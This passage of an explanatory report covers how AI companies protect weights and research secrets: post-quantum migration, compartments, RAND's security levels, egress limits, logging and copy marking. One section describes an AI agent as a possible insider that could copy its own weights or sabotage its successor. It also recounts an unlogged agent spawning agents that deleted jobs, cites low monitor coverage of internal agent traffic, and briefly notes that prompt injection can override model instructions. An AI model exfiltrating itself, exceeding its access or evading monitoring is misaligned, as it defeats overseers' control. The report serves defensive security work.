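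An eavesdropper sees 23, 5, 8 and 19, but not the secrets or the key. With numbers this small, anyone can try powers of 5 until one leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 23, which reveals the secret 6. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, or a related calculation with points on a curve. Ordinary computers would take far too long to work backwards from these with any published method. Quantum computers use the physics of very small particles to do some calculations much faster. A large enough one could find the secrets with a method that Peter Shor discovered in 1994, but nobody has announced a machine that large.

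The eavesdropper's recording contains the 8 and the 19 as well as the encrypted messages. If somebody finds a fast way to work backwards in 2035, the eavesdropper can calculate the key and read the messages. Even if the website switched to better encryption in 2027, the change would not protect what was recorded in 2024.

Most websites use fresh secrets for every connection and then discard them, a practice called forward secrecy. It prevents someone who steals a website's long-term key from reading older traffic. An attacker who can calculate the secrets from recorded traffic can still read it, but has to break each connection separately. If breaking one cost $10,000, an agency with $1 million could read only a hundred connections.

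A digital signature proves who sent a message or a software update. Someone who breaks a signature method in 2035 can forge new updates from then on, but the break doesn't let them read a conversation from 2026. Organisations worried about recorded traffic should therefore replace their method of agreeing on encryption keys before they replace their signature method.

### Mosca's inequality

The cryptographer Michele Mosca reduced the timing to a simple inequality. Let x be the number of years the information has to stay secret, y the years it will take to switch to new encryption, and z the years until someone can break the old encryption. There is a problem if:

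x + y > z

The last message under the old encryption goes out in year y and has to stay secret until year x + y. An attacker can read it from year z. If z is earlier than x + y, the message is exposed for x + y − z years.

Suppose a company needs three years to switch to new encryption, and an attacker will be able to break the old encryption eight years from now. These numbers and the lifetimes in the table are invented.

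| Information sent | Years it must stay secret (x) | x + y | Exposure of the last message when z = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A training technique | 2 | 5 | None |
| Business plans | 6 | 9 | 1 year |
| A user's conversation about an illness | 50 | 53 | 45 years |

The same reasoning shows which messages a faster switch would protect. A message is at risk if sent after year z − x. For the business plans this is year 2, so switching one year sooner would protect every plan the company sends from now on. For the conversations it is year −42, or 42 years ago, so every such conversation recorded so far is already at risk. A faster switch can protect only future conversations.

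Harvesting may therefore harm an AI company's customers more than the company itself. A rival gains almost nothing from recording a training technique that it can only read eight years later, but a government could still do a great deal of harm with the old conversations of a journalist, an official or a dissident.

Mosca's inequality is more useful for setting priorities than for making predictions. It treats z as a single date, but a rich state may be able to break the encryption years before a criminal group can, and might keep that secret. Experts have also disagreed for decades about when a large quantum computer will exist. z can also fall suddenly if someone finds a weakness in the encryption's mathematics that ordinary computers can exploit.

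### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI said that the cryptographic weaknesses they announced on 5 December 2026 were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Post-quantum encryption runs on ordinary computers but relies on mathematical problems that quantum computers are not known to solve quickly.

Both companies said they were moving the date for switching their own systems to the new standards from "several years out" to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. In Mosca's terms, this reduces y. If information has to stay secret for five years, and an attacker will be able to break the old encryption five years from now, everything a company sends before it switches is at risk. If "several years" meant four, the new date would reduce the future traffic at risk from four years' worth to less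 than seven months' worth.

The companies withheld their methods, the exact dates of their discoveries and the names of the affected algorithms. The dates might help a rival guess which models had made the discoveries and how long they had taken. Naming the algorithms would show attackers where to look. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026), the announcement was a strong sign that encryption was not about to collapse.

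This secrecy also makes it hard for others to judge the risk to recorded traffic. A weakness in how computers agree on keys could expose old recordings, while one in signatures would not. The companies did not say which they had found or how much computing an attack would need, so nobody outside can put a useful value on z. The advice to adopt the new standards is the same in either case, but a hospital that can afford to replace only a few systems this year would benefit from knowing more.

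Anthropic and OpenAI also pointed out that laboratories outside the United States are doing this research. If another group has already found the same weaknesses and kept them secret, z may be close to zero for some affected systems. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but secret codebreaking rarely leaves any.

The new encryption may have weaknesses of its own. In July 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack on SIKE, a post-quantum method that NIST was still considering as a standard. Their program broke one version in about an hour on a single processor core. The attack does not affect the standards NIST went on to adopt, because they rely on different mathematics. But SIKE had survived years of expert study, and anyone who had recorded traffic protected by SIKE alone could then have read it.

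Engineers reduce this risk by combining an old and a new method, so an attacker has to break both to obtain the key. Since 2024, Google's Chrome browser has done this by default with websites that support it. So even if a company has not finished switching, some of its traffic that eavesdroppers have recorded since then is much better protected than Mosca's inequality implies.

For older traffic, a company can only make the recordings less useful. It can replace every password and digital key sent under the old encryption, so that an attacker who reads them in 2035 cannot use them. It can also tell customers which of their data was sent this way. A business might then change a plan or warn a partner, although some data, such as a patient's medical history, cannot be changed.

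## Dividing knowledge inside an AI organisation

Better encryption keeps outsiders from reading stolen files, but employees still have to read those files to do their jobs. Dividing secrets into compartments limits how much any one employee could leak. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted strongly agreed that protecting algorithmic insights depends on compartments like these. The people who apply an insight have to know it, so the organisation has to keep that group small.

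### How to build a compartment

A company first classifies its documents. It might label each one internal, restricted or highly restricted, depending on how much a leak would help a rival or an attacker. It then groups related secrets into compartments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest, for example, keeping new model designs apart from methods of preparing training data, or separating general improvements from techniques that could give a model dangerous abilities. Each compartment gets a codeword that reveals nothing about its contents, and the list matching codewords to contents is also secret.

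Next, the company lists the people who may see each part, and adding a name requires approval. The people listed sign a confidentiality agreement that refers to the codeword and forbids them to discuss that part with colleagues who are not on its list.

The third step is to separate the systems, because a list of names doesn't protect a folder that everyone's account can still open. The compartment gets its own storage, code repository and chat channels, and the login system checks the list whenever someone tries to open them. Logs of what moves between compartments help security staff notice an employee who is gathering material from several of them in one place.

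Access needs regular review because it tends to accumulate. An engineer who joins a compartment for a two-week project may still be able to open its files two years later. Reviewers compare the access each person is approved for with what their account can actually open. A company can also grant access for a single task and have it expire automatically.

Finally, the company removes access when people change jobs. Most companies remember to close the accounts of people who leave, but it is easier to overlook someone who moves to another team. An engineer who has worked in four teams and kept all the old permissions effectively belongs to four compartments. Engineers also remember what they learned after their access ends, so RAND's framework adds a cooling-off period before someone moves between the most sensitive compartments. The experts thought former employees were among the few risks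 that even amateur attackers could exploit.

### What a company gains by dividing a project

Suppose 120 people work on a project with 12 valuable insights, and each person has a 2 percent chance of leaking each year, independently of the others. Anyone who leaks gives away everything they can read. The company could let everyone read everything, or split the project into six compartments, each with 20 people and two insights. The last column of the table adds five managers who can read all six compartments.

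| | No compartments | Six compartments | Six compartments and five managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who know a given insight | 120 | 20 | 25 |
| Chance that it leaks within a year | 91% | 33% | 40% |
| Insights an ordinary member can take | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Average number of insights leaked in a year | 10.9 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Chance that one person leaks all 12 | 91% | 0% | 10% |

The compartments make each leak smaller, but the chance that at least one of the 120 people leaks something is 91 percent with or without them. If the staff were much more reliable, with a leak rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, dividing the project would reduce the average loss almost sixfold.

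The company can lose all its secrets at once only through the five managers, so it should vet them most carefully. It should also ask whether all five need the technical details, since a manager can often decide which project gets more computing power by looking only at results.

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner estimates that perhaps dozens of people at a laboratory need the details of a given breakthrough, which suggests that groups of about 20 are realistic. He also compares AI companies with quantitative trading firms, which use mathematical models to buy and sell investments. People at these firms told him that they could destroy their employer's advantage in an hour's conversation with a competitor, yet the firms mostly keep their secrets. This is encouraging, but trading firms can often pay departing staff to stay out of the industry for months. California, where several leading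 AI companies are based, does not enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor.

### The Manhattan Project

People who want AI companies to divide knowledge into compartments usually point to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. General Leslie Groves, who ran it from September 1942, called compartments the heart of its security. In his memoir *Now It Can Be Told* (1962), he wrote that each man should know "everything he needed to know to do his job and nothing else".

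The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, and most of them did not know they were helping to build a bomb. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, young women kept the needles on dials within set limits without knowing that their machines were separating uranium. Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945.

These measures worked against Germany. When ten captured German scientists heard about Hiroshima in August 1945, some at first refused to believe that the Americans had built an atomic bomb. British intelligence was secretly recording their conversations, so they were probably not pretending.

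The measures failed against the Soviet Union. Two of its spies, the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, worked at Los Alamos, where the divisions were weakest, and both passed on information about the plutonium bomb. The laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, believed that scientists could not design the bomb without discussing it across groups, so he held a weekly meeting for the scientific staff. Groves disliked the meetings but accepted them.

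George Koval, another Soviet spy, got past the compartments at Oak Ridge because his job, monitoring radiation to protect workers, took him from building to building. Like the managers in the example, safety staff may have to cross boundaries that confine everyone else.

The compartments also created a danger. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled in a talk published as *Los Alamos from Below* that a colleague, Emilio Segrè, found Oak Ridge staff handling uranium in ways that could have started a chain reaction, because nobody had told them that a much smaller amount of uranium becomes dangerous when it is dissolved in water. Oppenheimer sent Feynman to explain, and the engineers redesigned the plant. Need-to-know had failed because the people applying it misjudged what the workers needed to know.

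Groves also had advantages that an AI company lacks. He had to keep his main secret for only about three years, and much of it was on paper at sites hundreds of miles apart, so nobody could search all the files from one desk.

### RAND's five security levels

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways to steal an insight. Six are specific to insights, including reading a screen over someone's shoulder and drawing out a secret in conversation. They also describe five levels of protection, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the last.

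| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Main measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with some skill, several days and up to $1,000 | Basic security, such as two-step login, encryption and software that detects intruders |
| 2 | One skilled professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Informal need-to-know, access based on a person's role, exit procedures for leavers, protection for whistleblowers |
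| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Formal compartments, checks on new staff, monitoring for unusual behaviour, a ban on personal devices and USB drives |
| 4 | A leading state agency using 100 specialists for a year and up to $10 million | Separate encryption keys for each compartment, two-person access, networks cut off from the internet, approval for travel |
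| 5 | A top state's highest priority, with 1,000 specialists, several years and up to $1 billion | Isolated buildings, government-standard vetting, no remote work, staff confined to one compartment |

Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it. The levels build on RAND's earlier framework for weights, but a company can choose different levels for its weights and its insights. It might protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 if it thinks thieves are more likely to want the weights. RAND does not recommend a level for any particular company.

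A disgruntled researcher has far less money than a criminal gang but already has access, and RAND judged that stopping either would take a similar investment. An employee working for a foreign intelligence service is harder to stop. Even level 4 security mainly limits such a person to one compartment, because planted spies are so hard to detect.

RAND is also less confident about level 5, the top of the scale. It says a system at each of the first four levels can "likely" stop the attacker it is designed for, or most of that attacker's operations, but only that someone "could plausibly" claim this for level 5.

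### How one request changes with the level

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with a fictional researcher, Dr Chen, who chooses training data. Another team has a secret recipe that greatly reduces the computing needed for training, and Chen wants to know how well it works with different kinds of data.

Without compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen downloads it to her laptop. At level 1, the company encrypts and logs these exchanges, but any employee's account can still open the recipe. An attacker therefore needs only one employee's password and a way past the two-step login.

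At level 2, Chen asks her manager, who contacts the other team's leader. The leader sends a summary of how the results vary with the data and leaves out the recipe, which Chen doesn't need. Protecting the recipe depends entirely on the leader's judgement, since no system would stop the leader from sending the full document.

Level 3 makes the boundary formal. The recipe is in a compartment called ALPINE, and Chen works in one called SUMMIT. An ALPINE researcher prepares the summary, the compartment's owner approves it, and a monitoring system raises an alert because nothing has passed between the two compartments before. Someone trying to collect secrets from many compartments would leave a record of many such requests.

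At level 4, two ALPINE members have to approve the transfer. Each compartment also has its own encryption keys, so an intruder who controlled every SUMMIT server couldn't read ALPINE's files. At level 5, Chen does not know who works in ALPINE. Her question goes through administrators who are not cleared to see technical material. Two researchers write the answer, and a security officer checks it. Two people then carry it on a removable drive to a handover point.

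Chen gets much the same summary at every level from 2 upwards. Each higher level makes it harder for an attacker to get the rest of the recipe, and at level 5 a spy agency would need a separate operation against each compartment.

### What levels 4 and 5 demand of staff

At Level 4, employees need approval to travel abroad, particularly to high-risk countries, and must report relationships that someone could use to put pressure on them. The company reviews papers and posts that might touch on sensitive work. Its security team looks for unusual patterns in building entries, meetings and communications. Staff can work remotely only from approved offices and may be searched when they leave a secure area. They must also take holidays, so that a colleague covering their work can notice anything wrong.

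The buildings change too. Staff leave their phones outside, sensitive areas have no Wi-Fi, and special rooms block sound and radio signals.

At level 5, people can handle or discuss the most valuable insights only in secure areas approved to the standard for US intelligence facilities. The company may require staff to live on or beside the site and may forbid some of them to travel to certain places. It can also limit access to people with a security clearance from a single country, which would exclude many of the foreign researchers AI companies employ. The most sensitive compartments use different suppliers, so that one compromised supplier cannot expose them all.

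A company may need government help with some of this, especially vetting. The buildings can take years to approve and construct, so RAND advises companies that might eventually need level 5 to start planning now.

### Where the experts disagreed

The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2. They also agreed that people were the main risk, whether as spies or as employees who talk too freely at conferences and parties. They disagreed about the physical measures. Some participants from traditional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and radio shielding were necessary or worth the money, while most from intelligence considered them essential against states.

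The hidden recorder found at OpenAI supports some of the intelligence specialists' measures, since it had nothing to do with breaking into computers. Searching a room or controlling what people bring into it might stop such a recorder, but soundproof walls do not stop one that is already inside.

The experts also argued about how strict measures would affect productivity and company culture. Supporters generally accepted that the drawbacks would be large, and critics generally accepted that the measures would be needed to stop the most capable attackers. They disagreed about whether the protection justified the drawbacks in a particular company. Better security research alone won't settle this, because the answer depends on how much the company's insights are worth.

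### What AI companies have done

OpenAI's use of compartments is the best documented. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had adopted "information tenting", under which employees could access only the projects they had clearance for. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* gives the example of the o1 reasoning model, codenamed Strawberry during development. Staff on the project could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access. OpenAI said the changes were part of a broader investment in security and that no specific incident had prompted them.

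OpenAI began using fingerprint scanners at some office doors and kept its most sensitive technology on computers that never connect to the internet, according to Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*. Some staff found the early rules on access to project information almost unworkable. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times. All-or-nothing access is also a security problem, because someone who needs one fact from a project must receive all of it. OpenAI later refined the rules.

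Tenting one project did not close off the large code repository staff shared, though OpenAI says it has since restricted access to sensitive work. Two people told Reuters that Thibault Sottiaux, a senior product executive, had recently taken charge of an effort to secure the company's internal systems. One of them said Sottiaux had moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work in August, according to AsiaOne. That would be a very large commitment, but the figure comes from one unnamed person.

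On 2 November OpenAI announced plans for a "security sprint" in which researchers from an outside company, Cathedral, would use OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses in OpenAI's defences. The announcement does not show that OpenAI has divided its information any further.

In May 2025 Anthropic said it had introduced more than 100 security controls with the release of Claude Opus 4, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the model's weights. It designed these controls mainly to stop criminals and other attackers outside government, and did not aim to stop sophisticated insiders. Google DeepMind included a security scale from 0 to 4 in its 2024 safety framework and, according to Situational Awareness, acknowledged that it was then at level 0. Google has since revised the framework. Both companies' documents deal with protecting weights, so they give little idea of how many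 employees can read a training recipe.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies report their access controls and the number of people at each level of access. Companies would send this part of the report to regulators confidentially, because a public description of the defences could help a malicious insider.

### Travel limits on Chinese AI staff

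The Chinese state has applied one of RAND's most intrusive measures, travel restrictions. New exit and entry rules took effect on 15 September 2026. They allow exit bans on people whom officials consider a danger to the country's industrial or technological security, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). 黃 (2026) writes in *怕都跑去美國？* that the person must also have broken rules, such as those on exporting technology.

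The rules are public, but reports about particular AI companies depend on unnamed sources. Bloomberg reported in May that leading AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed approval before going abroad. In September it reported that the requirement now covered the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short trips. According to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), two sources said officials had already told several specialists about the change. The restrictions are not a complete ban, and it is unclear whether they apply to every restricted employee's family.

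China already had similar limits for nuclear scientists, executives of state companies and key university researchers (吳, 2026, *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*). Officials became more worried about losing AI specialists after the American company Meta bought Manus, a Chinese AI company, for $2 billion. China later ordered Meta to undo the deal.

DeepSeek publishes its weights, so the restrictions on its staff make sense mainly as a way to protect what the engineers know. The restrictions make it harder for a foreign company to hire an engineer or for a foreign agency to meet one discreetly. But a travel ban does not stop an engineer from messaging someone an insight that is short enough to say aloud.

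### AI agents that can read everything

An AI agent with broad access can undo carefully designed compartments. Suppose a company lets an agent read every repository so that it can answer engineers' questions. Chen, who cannot open ALPINE's files, asks it how the training recipe works. The agent opens the files with its own account and sends her an explanation. The login system allows this because the agent's account is authorised to read the files.

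In the 120-person example, this would again let everyone learn all 12 insights, as in the first column of the table. An attacker who took over one employee's account could learn them too. Security specialists at leading AI companies told RAND they were increasingly worried about internal tools revealing information in this way.

An organisation should give each agent its own identity and permissions, then limit every request further by the permissions of the person making it. If an agent may read ALPINE and SUMMIT but Chen may read only SUMMIT, the agent should open only SUMMIT's files when working for her. If it asks a second agent for help, the same limit should apply to the second agent. Temporary access for a single task suits agents especially well because they can request it again in seconds.

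The system has to apply these limits before the text reaches the model, because a model can't reveal a secret it never received. Letting the agent read everything and instructing it to keep ALPINE's secrets from outsiders is less reliable. People regularly persuade models to ignore their instructions, and a malicious instruction hidden in a document could have the same effect.

Answers need labels as well. A summary drawn from ALPINE files should be labelled ALPINE, or the agent will gradually put restricted material in open folders. The agent's saved notes, and any search index that contains copies of the original text, should carry the same label.

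Even with perfect file permissions, an agent can assemble a secret from facts that its user is allowed to see. Abdulrahman Alfozan allegedly asked OpenAI's staff tools about rooms, calendars and executives' travel. It is unclear from public reports whether the tools gave him anything he couldn't have opened with his own account. If they didn't, stricter permissions would have helped only if OpenAI had also decided that most engineers didn't need that information. Monitoring for unusual series of questions might have helped.

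An AI agent may also be an insider threat. Delaney and colleagues warn that models used within AI companies often have access to training systems, security controls and even weights, and that automating AI research will require giving them more access. A model that misbehaved could use this access to copy its own weights or sabotage its successor. Some internal versions also lack the safeguards of public models, so they may be more likely to help an employee with a suspicious request. An agent that tests code for one team should therefore have no more access than a contractor hired for the same job.

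Permissions are hardest to enforce once a company has trained a model on its secrets. If the training data included documents from ALPINE and SUMMIT, the model may be able to explain both recipes without opening any files. The company can keep sensitive insights out of the training data, or train a separate model for each compartment and restrict it to that compartment's members. RAND includes controls on such training data at level 2, before it requires any formal compartments.

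## Blocking large transfers and tracing copies

Compartments limit who can open a secret, but an engineer with permission to open a model's weights may also be able to send them elsewhere. An egress limit slows this down by capping how much data can leave the computers that hold the weights. A tight enough limit makes a large file hard to steal again, as it was when disks were expensive.

### How long an egress limit delays a thief

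Under an egress limit, the time a transfer takes depends on the permitted rate instead of the connection's full speed:

time = file size ÷ permitted rate

Transferring the 890 gigabytes (7.12 trillion bits) of DeepSeek's V4 Pro weights out of a network takes about two hours at one gigabit per second and about 82 days at one megabit per second.

| Permitted rate | V4 Pro's weights (890 gigabytes) | A million lines of code (40 megabytes) | A page of notes (3 kilobytes) |
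|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2 hours | 0.3 seconds | Almost no time |
| 100 megabits per second | 20 hours | 3 seconds | Almost no time |
| 10 megabits per second | 8 days | 32 seconds | Almost no time |
| 1 megabit per second | 82 days | 5 minutes | 0.02 seconds |
| 0.1 megabits per second | 2.3 years | 53 minutes | 0.2 seconds |

The limit does not protect short secrets. To delay a page of notes by 82 days, a company would have to limit outgoing data to one bit every five minutes, which would be too slow for anyone to work with.

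A company can also choose a transfer limit based on the delay it wants. A limit of about 0.23 megabits per second would make copying out V4 Pro's weights take a year. It would still allow 2.4 gigabytes out a day, or roughly 600 million tokens of text.

The delay helps only if somebody notices the transfer before it finishes. Suppose, for illustration, that the security team has a 5 percent chance of spotting it on any given day. A thief who needs two hours will almost certainly finish unnoticed. The chance of finishing unnoticed falls to about two in three for a thief who needs eight days, and to 1.5 percent for one who needs 82 days. The last figure is probably too low, because if the team has missed a transfer for a month, its monitoring tools may be unable to detect it at all.

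The limit also has to apply to the total traffic leaving the protected area, not to each machine separately, because a thousand servers limited to one megabit per second each could together send a gigabit per second. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) shows that compression can reduce the amount of data a thief needs to send, so a company should set its limit well below what the full file size suggests.

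### The SL5 standard and its main assumption

The most detailed public design for egress limits is the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), released as a first draft in March 2026. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with AI companies, data centre operators and government specialists. SL5 means Security Level 5, the top of RAND's scale. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to.

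The design keeps the weights in "Weight Enclaves", small isolated networks that each occupy a single site. The enclaves sit inside a larger research network that has no connection to the internet. Hardware at the edge of each enclave limits how fast data can leave.

Thiergart and colleagues say that this assumes the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and that the company needs other controls where that is false.

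How much a limit on outgoing data would slow a thief depends on who uses the model. Suppose a company sends its customers a trillion tokens a day. At four characters a token, this is four terabytes of text, so about every five hours the company sends out as much data as V4 Pro's weights contain. A limit loose enough for this service would hardly delay a thief. But if the users are 1,000 researchers inside the company who each receive a million tokens a day, the total is only four gigabytes. At that rate, a thief would need more than seven months to copy the weights out.

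The SL5 design suits internal research. Thiergart and colleagues expect its main user to be a company whose models do much of its AI research and are therefore worth more inside the company than on sale. Because the network has no outside connections, a company that sells access to its best model has to run another copy of the weights somewhere less isolated.

A company can tighten the limit by sending less data out of the enclave. The enclave can pass on only a model's final answer, without its reasoning, or combine many results into one. The protected model could also write only the plan for an experiment and have less capable models outside the enclave carry it out.

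Text also compresses well. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) reports that common software shrinks most text to about a third of its size, and that methods using language models can shrink some kinds to about a tenth. At a tenth of the size, the 1,000 researchers would need only 400 megabytes a day, and copying the weights out at that rate would take about six years.

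Rinberg and colleagues also tried a more extreme method, in which a small Claude model answered a problem, asked a larger one ten yes-or-no questions about its approach and then revised its answer. Only ten bits had to come from the larger model. Of the problems that the small model had got wrong and a stronger model had got right, it corrected between 23 and 72 percent on the easier tests and 7 to 38 percent on the harder ones. But much of the improvement came from having a second try. When the small model answered its own questions, it did nearly as well on several tests and better on AIME problems, where it corrected 11 percent instead of 7. Ordinary compression is therefore a safer basis for setting a limit.

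Some legitimate transfers are too large for any tight limit. Thiergart and colleagues propose that staff carry these between sites on encrypted drives. This could make it impractical to train one model across several data centres, because the centres have to exchange large amounts of data during training. The draft leaves open both this problem and what the permitted rates should be.

### Why the limit should be in hardware

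An administrator can raise a limit set in software, and so can an intruder who has taken over the administrator's account. A separate device that physically cannot send more than one megabit per second still enforces that limit even if the intruder controls every server behind it. NIST's general security catalogue, on which Thiergart and colleagues based their draft, also rates hardware enforcement as stronger than software enforcement.

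A cap has another advantage over software that inspects outgoing files, because it only requires counting bits, while the software must recognise stolen data to stop it. Thiergart and colleagues still recommend inspecting traffic, but they treat the cap as the measure that still works if everything else fails.

Hardware is more secure but less convenient because nobody can raise the limit for an afternoon when a research team has an urgent deadline. The device also needs protection, since someone who could reach it might replace it or connect another cable. The draft therefore puts this equipment in guarded rooms where at least two authorised people must be present.

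### What Anthropic has published about its limits

Anthropic introduced egress limits in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. According to its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the system can block a transfer when it detects unusual traffic. Anthropic called the limits preliminary and more experimental than its other controls, many of which were already common at security-conscious organisations. It did not say that the limits were tight enough to stop a theft, but it expected them to become low enough over time to make it very difficult to steal the weights before someone noticed.

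To set the limits, staff had to work out what data was leaving the company's systems and why. Knowing this made suspicious transfers easier to recognise, an early benefit that had little to do with the size of the weights.

In its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic listed egress limits first among ten notable controls and said they slowed the theft of "multi-terabyte" weights and made attempts easier to detect. As in 2025, it did not claim to stop sophisticated insiders or states that target it specifically. It defines sophisticated insiders as people who have standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Their exclusion matters a good deal because they are the employees who could most easily take the weights.

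Anthropic's next report listed the same kind of limits, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security specialist. The company had redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without saying which. It has not published the permitted rate in any of these documents, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take. Publishing the rate would help an attacker plan, but without it the public has to take the strength of the limits on trust.

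Anthropic also expects more attempts at theft as it blocks other ways of obtaining its models' abilities, such as distillation. In 2025 it described egress limits as a step towards keeping weights on fully isolated networks. By May 2026, in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, it doubted that such networks were feasible within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. The SL5 Task Force is aiming to have them slightly later than that, so both may be right, in which case the most valuable weights could exist before the networks meant to hold them.

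### Encryption, approvals and disabled ports

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report that shaped much of the later work on this subject, recommended egress limits among other measures. It identified 38 ways to attack a company's weights and proposed the five security levels that others have since adapted. It advised companies to keep all copies of their weights on a few closely monitored systems and to give fewer people access. It also urged them to start immediately on the parts of level 5 that would take longest, including physical limits on bandwidth and hardware that protects weights while a model is running.

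Ordinary encryption protects weights on a disk or in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them before it can use them in calculations, and an intruder who controls the server might read them then. In confidential computing, the chip holds the key and decrypts the weights inside its own protected memory, so the rest of the server has access only to encrypted data. Thiergart and colleagues found that current chips fall short of SL5 requirements. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend partly on the server's main processor for this protection, and chip makers generally do not promise that their hardware will resist physical attacks. New chips take years to design, so AI companies have to ask for better ones long before they need them.

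Requiring two people to approve access to the weights makes it harder for one dishonest employee, or one stolen account, to reach them. Anthropic also requires a physical security key and a stated reason, and the permission expires automatically. If 2 percent of staff were dishonest, both people in a random pair would be dishonest about once in 2,500 cases. The protection also depends on the second person reading the request, which is harder to ensure when requests arrive every few minutes.

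Network limits don't stop someone from copying weights to a portable drive. Companies can disable the USB ports on machines that handle weights and let only approved devices connect to those machines. The SL5 draft also calls for removing wireless equipment from the rooms that house the network. None of these measures protects a copy already on a researcher's laptop, so a company has to find and delete such copies before it can rely on its limits.

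### What access logs can and cannot prove

These barriers do little to protect short secrets, so a company also needs to find out who took one. Cheap storage helps because the company can afford to record almost every time someone opens a file. Suppose 5,000 employees and AI agents each generate 10,000 log entries a day, at 500 bytes an entry. A year of logs would take up about nine terabytes. That much disk space costs around $460 at 2026 prices and would have cost $48 million in 1990.

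A good log records which account opened a file, when, from which device and where any copy was sent, which can quickly shorten a long list of suspects. In 2017 the news site The Intercept published a secret NSA report about Russian hacking. According to an FBI affidavit, the agency's records showed that six people had printed the report and that one of them, a contractor called Reality Winner, had been in email contact with the site. She pleaded guilty the following year.

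The logs did not show Winner handing over the document, so investigators needed other evidence for that. A log entry may identify an account without proving who was using it. Companies can make the entries more trustworthy by adding to each one a short code calculated from the entry before it. If someone later alters or removes an entry, the codes after it no longer match.

Logs don't record what happens after information reaches a screen. An engineer who reads a training recipe for work leaves the same entry as one who memorises it for a competitor. Photographs taken with a phone and conversations in a car park leave no entry. A log can come close to proving the theft of a large file, because few people have a good reason to send a terabyte to a private account. But when someone steals an idea, the log often shows only that the suspect was one of many people who knew it.

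Logging also has to be switched on. In a case from Anthropic's August report, recounted on ai.rud.is, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive group of computers. The company was not logging the employee's AI use. The agent started other agents, and one of them deleted many jobs running there. Anthropic believes that the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this.

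In another case, a setting at Anthropic that turned off a safety filter for outside contractors also turned off the record of what the filter would have flagged. Nobody noticed for nearly a year, during which the contractors had about 133 million exchanges with the models. If Anthropic had saved only the filter's alerts, it would have had nothing to search, but it had kept transcripts. It searched them afterwards and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

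Checking logs costs much more than storing them. Anthropic's automated monitors examined a quarter of the more consequential actions by its common coding agents, but only 0.2 percent of some other internal traffic in which models used tools. If an agent took 100 harmful actions in that traffic, a monitor would have about an 18 percent chance of examining at least one. Anthropic plans to keep central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027 and to have AI models search them for suspicious behaviour by people and AI agents.

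Decoys need much less checking. In October 2024, Anthropic said in plans published with its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) that it would plant fake model weights in its systems. Nobody needs a fake file for their work, so almost any attempt to open one deserves an investigation.

### Marking individual copies

A company can also make every copy of a secret document slightly different. Suppose a document has seven places where either of two words would do, such as "about" or "roughly". That allows 2⁷, or 128, versions, enough to give 100 readers one each. If the text appears in a newspaper or at a rival company, the pattern of words identifies the copy it came from. Making the versions by hand was tedious, but software can now produce one whenever somebody opens the document, and storing them all costs almost nothing.

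The same idea works for weights. The owner changes some of them very slightly, in a pattern that does not noticeably affect the model's answers, and uses a different pattern for each data centre or partner. Brown and colleagues compared these marks with two other defences, making weights harder to compress and making them harder to find. They considered marks the most promising because they are cheap and reasonably robust.

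A mark identifies a copy, but it does not show who leaked it. If a burglar steals a marked document from an honest employee's desk, the mark points to the employee. Investigators should compare the mark with the access logs before accusing anyone.

The owner also has to see the stolen copy to read its mark. This is likely if someone posts the weights online, as happened with Meta's LLaMA, but a foreign agency that runs stolen weights in its own data centre may never show them to anyone else. A mark in a document's wording is lost when someone explains the idea in their own words. Marks are most useful for discouraging staff or partners who might pass on a file if they thought nobody would trace it.

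### Why trade-secret law encourages tighter control

A company that identifies a thief may want to sue or ask prosecutors to bring charges. Under US federal law, information counts as a trade secret only if it is valuable because others do not generally know it and its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. Trade secrets can include weights, source code and algorithmic insights. A company that lets visitors see a training recipe on a whiteboard may lose legal protection for it.

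The measures a company takes to protect its trade secrets do not have to be perfect, since any theft shows that they failed at least once. Courts consider factors such as confidentiality agreements, passwords, restricted access and whether staff knew the information was secret. In the case against Linwei Ding, prosecutors described Google's guards, cameras, door badges, employment agreements and network monitoring. The logs that helped Google find the theft were therefore also evidence that it had tried to protect its secrets.

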